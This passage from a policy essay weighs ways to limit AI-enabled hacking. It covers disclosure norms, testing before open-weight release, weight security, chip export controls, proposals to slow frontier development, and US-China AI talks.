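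Two older attempts to suppress dangerous information suggest how long such secrecy lasts. In 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. In March the US government obtained a court order blocking publication, under a law that treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even when a private citizen works it out.

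The lawsuit made other people curious, and some of them pieced together the same ideas. One was Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, who explained them in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The court order had delayed publication by about half a year and had drawn far more attention to the article than the magazine could have drawn alone. Readers still lacked the plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb, whereas someone who reads a working exploit needs only a computer to use it.

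In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin created forms of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to publish the conclusions without the methods. The following month, the researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments, and it lasted about a year.

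The plan to leave out the methods failed, partly because nobody had a workable way to get them to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The board reversed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised versions of the papers. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government required him to get an export licence. The dispute delayed the details by about six months. Its more lasting result was a new US policy under which agencies review federally funded work on certain dangerous pathogens for possible misuse. This review can happen before anyone has written a paper.

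Unlike the flu researchers, security researchers already have private channels for sharing dangerous findings. They can report a flaw to the software's maker and share an exploit with vetted colleagues. The objection that capable attackers will discover the technique anyway is a good argument against permanent secrecy, but researchers can hold back just the working code until most users have installed the patch. If they immediately publish how to detect the attack, defenders still have most of what they need.

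Any such custom depends on thousands of researchers in many countries, and the code stops being secret as soon as one of them posts it. Overworked maintainers may not cooperate either, as curl's move to public reports shows.

### Conditions on open release

No one can control an open-weight model once it is published. A government could require developers to test the model just before publication, and to omit dangerous material from training if the tests turn out badly.

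A useful test has to cover what people could turn the model into after downloading it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that even this version stayed below the "High" level in its safety rules. The tester also needs to compare the model with models that people can already download. If GLM-5.3 writes better exploits than the new model, blocking the new model's release protects almost nobody.

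American companies have so far submitted to government testing by agreement. Just Security reports that three more developers agreed in the spring to have CAISI run tests before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to make testing compulsory. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes that agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models for dangers including hacking, and that regulators be able to block a release. His proposed law would exempt smaller companies.

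David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while companies that make small custom models cannot. Safety advocates answer that small models are dangerous too, especially when people can download and alter them. The law could address both concerns by requiring testing only by whoever trained the original model and anyone who later trains it for security work. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer billing questions adds no hacking skill.

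Foreign developers are the harder problem. The leading open-weight models of 2026 came from China, and an American law would not bind Z.ai or DeepSeek. Such a law might even make things worse. If American companies had to omit security material and Chinese companies did not, a defender who needed to run a model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did in July, would have another reason to choose a Chinese one.

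But foreign developers have behaved as if rules might reach them. Several Chinese companies held back skills or weights in the autumn, while their government was considering an export ban. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, even when the weights are open. Developers can ignore this requirement only if they forgo European business.

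Just Security argues that safeguards can work only if every model with dangerous abilities has them, including Chinese open-weight models, and that this will take negotiation as well as regulation. A country that acts alone therefore gets little protection from strict release rules, though it can write and test rules that others might later adopt.

### Slowing the spread

Companies that keep their weights private still have to protect them from theft. In 2024, the research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection, from stopping amateurs to stopping the best-funded operations of the most capable states, and judged that no developer could yet reach the top level. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).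 It is also replacing outside software components with its own.

Every scheme for giving vetted defenders a stronger model depends on attackers being unable to steal it, so preventing theft is worth the trouble even if it protects a lead of only a few months. A developer can strengthen its own security without waiting for anyone else. A government could also require it to do so. Foreign developers who would not comply matter less for this policy, because the law protects the models held by the country's own companies.

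In the spring, the White House accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Closing suspicious accounts gives only limited protection against distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. A competitor can open new accounts or buy answers through a reseller, and its requests can look like a busy customer's. The classifiers that already keep exploits out of a model's answers are better protection against copying its hacking skill.

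#### Chip controls

Chip controls affect even competitors who can build models without stealing weights or copying another model's answers. The United States limits which AI chips China may buy. The best chip Chinese companies can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes as Nvidia's second-tier chip (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chinese companies could get around these limits by renting better chips in other countries. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

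IAPS supports such controls because people need computing power to use a model as well as to train it. In AISI's simulated attacks, letting a model generate ten times as much text improved its results by up to 59 percent. A state that wanted to search all of a rival's software for flaws would need many chips, even if it had downloaded the model for free. An ordinary criminal wouldn't. An attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost only about a dollar in rented computing time, and nobody can enforce an export rule against someone who needs so little computing power.

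The main reason to doubt the controls is that Chinese developers stayed within four to seven months of the American leaders in security while the controls were in force. The reinforcement learning that Z.ai credits for GLM-5.3's gains may also need fewer chips than training a new base model. Defenders of the controls can answer that without them the lag might have been two months, or none, though no one can test this. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while trying to make their own chips, and he thinks they are probably many years behind.

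The administration has not decided how long to keep the limits. Head Topics reports that President Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

### Slowing the frontier

Slowing the development of stronger models might seem the most direct way to give defenders more time, but it depends on what the followers do. Suppose open-weight developers are *L* months behind, and the leaders delay their next model by *s* months. If the followers depend on copying the leaders, attackers get the next level of skill *s* months later than they otherwise would, and vetted defenders keep their full head start. If the followers train independently and don't slow down,

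defenders' head start = *L* − *s*

If the lag is five months and the delay is three, the head start shrinks to two months and attackers wait no longer than before. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, since Chinese developers appear to learn from American models but also make progress of their own. The more careful proposals therefore try to include everyone.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that had 1,171 signatures at a later count. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown in AI development possible, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their main worry is AI that automates AI research. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who signed, also pointed to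 tests such as ExploitGym, in which models already exploit real software.

On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models. He proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry regulate the pace together, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping the chip controls. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On September 29, the four laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

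The companies had strong commercial reasons not to follow through. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump as obstacles. Anthropic went public on November 19, which made it answerable to public shareholders.

In a second essay on November 30, Amodei turned the idea into five principles for a law. The law would require testing and embedded evaluators, and companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety, though he did not specify the levels. A "speed limit" would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work.

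Anthropic's own such wait is only 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller experiments continue. By the formula above, a six-week delay that no competitor joined would shorten a five-month head start by at most about a month and a half. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different limit, on how much smarter than humans AI systems may become. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

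Amodei now says that only a law can make every company comply, but as of early December there was no such law. Ya Libnan reports no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Trump told the November APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI).

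Some critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing itself. Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build the technology first. A ban on superintelligence would do little about hacking, because models far short of that level already write working exploits.

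#### The talks with China

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI with a Chinese delegation, which turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits on a capability "as being a trap." The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

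Mythos Preview revived the talks. In May 2026 Bessent said the governments would set up a protocol to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." This is the most promising aim either government has named on hacking, because a ransomware gang with a Chinese model can attack Chinese hospitals too. But the aim is hard to reconcile with open-weight releases, which anyone can download, so a serious protocol would have to cover what Chinese companies publish.

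In September the governments agreed to something more modest, setting up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two must agree on how bad an incident has to be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in the same report that these limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

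Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If Chinese regulators adopted such tests, that could resolve much of the objection that release rules apply only in the United States. After the meeting, he announced only an agreement that humans must remain involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the summit contains this agreement, and neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

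The United States announced its newest chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Chinese officials are likely to see them as confirming the suspicions Sullivan described. Amodei wants both chip controls and coordination. The two are consistent, because the controls protect the lead that an American slowdown would put at risk, but each tightening may make China less willing to slow down too.

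| Policy | What it acts on | Who must comply | If only one country adopts it | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger defence | The systems under attack | Software makers, maintainers and operators | Works, and its patches also help other countries | Makes them less useful to attackers |
| Publishing less | New techniques and working exploits | Researchers everywhere | Weak, because anyone abroad can publish | Keeps new techniques from their users for a while |
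| Conditions on open release | The next open-weight models | Developers that publish weights | Weak while foreign developers release comparable models | No effect |
| Weight security | The private weights of hosted models | The companies that hold them | Works for that country's own models | No effect |
| Action against distillation | The answers of hosted models | The companies that sell access | Slows copying of that country's models, but not independent training | No effect |
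| Chip controls | Computing power | Chip makers, exporters and data centres | Works while that country and its allies control the supply | Limits very large-scale use, but not cheap attacks |
| Slowing the frontier | The development of stronger models | Every leading developer | May shrink the defenders' head start | No effect |
| US-China dialogue | Incident warnings, testing methods and possibly release rules | Both governments, and through them their companies | Cannot work | No direct effect, though a warning may limit the damage |
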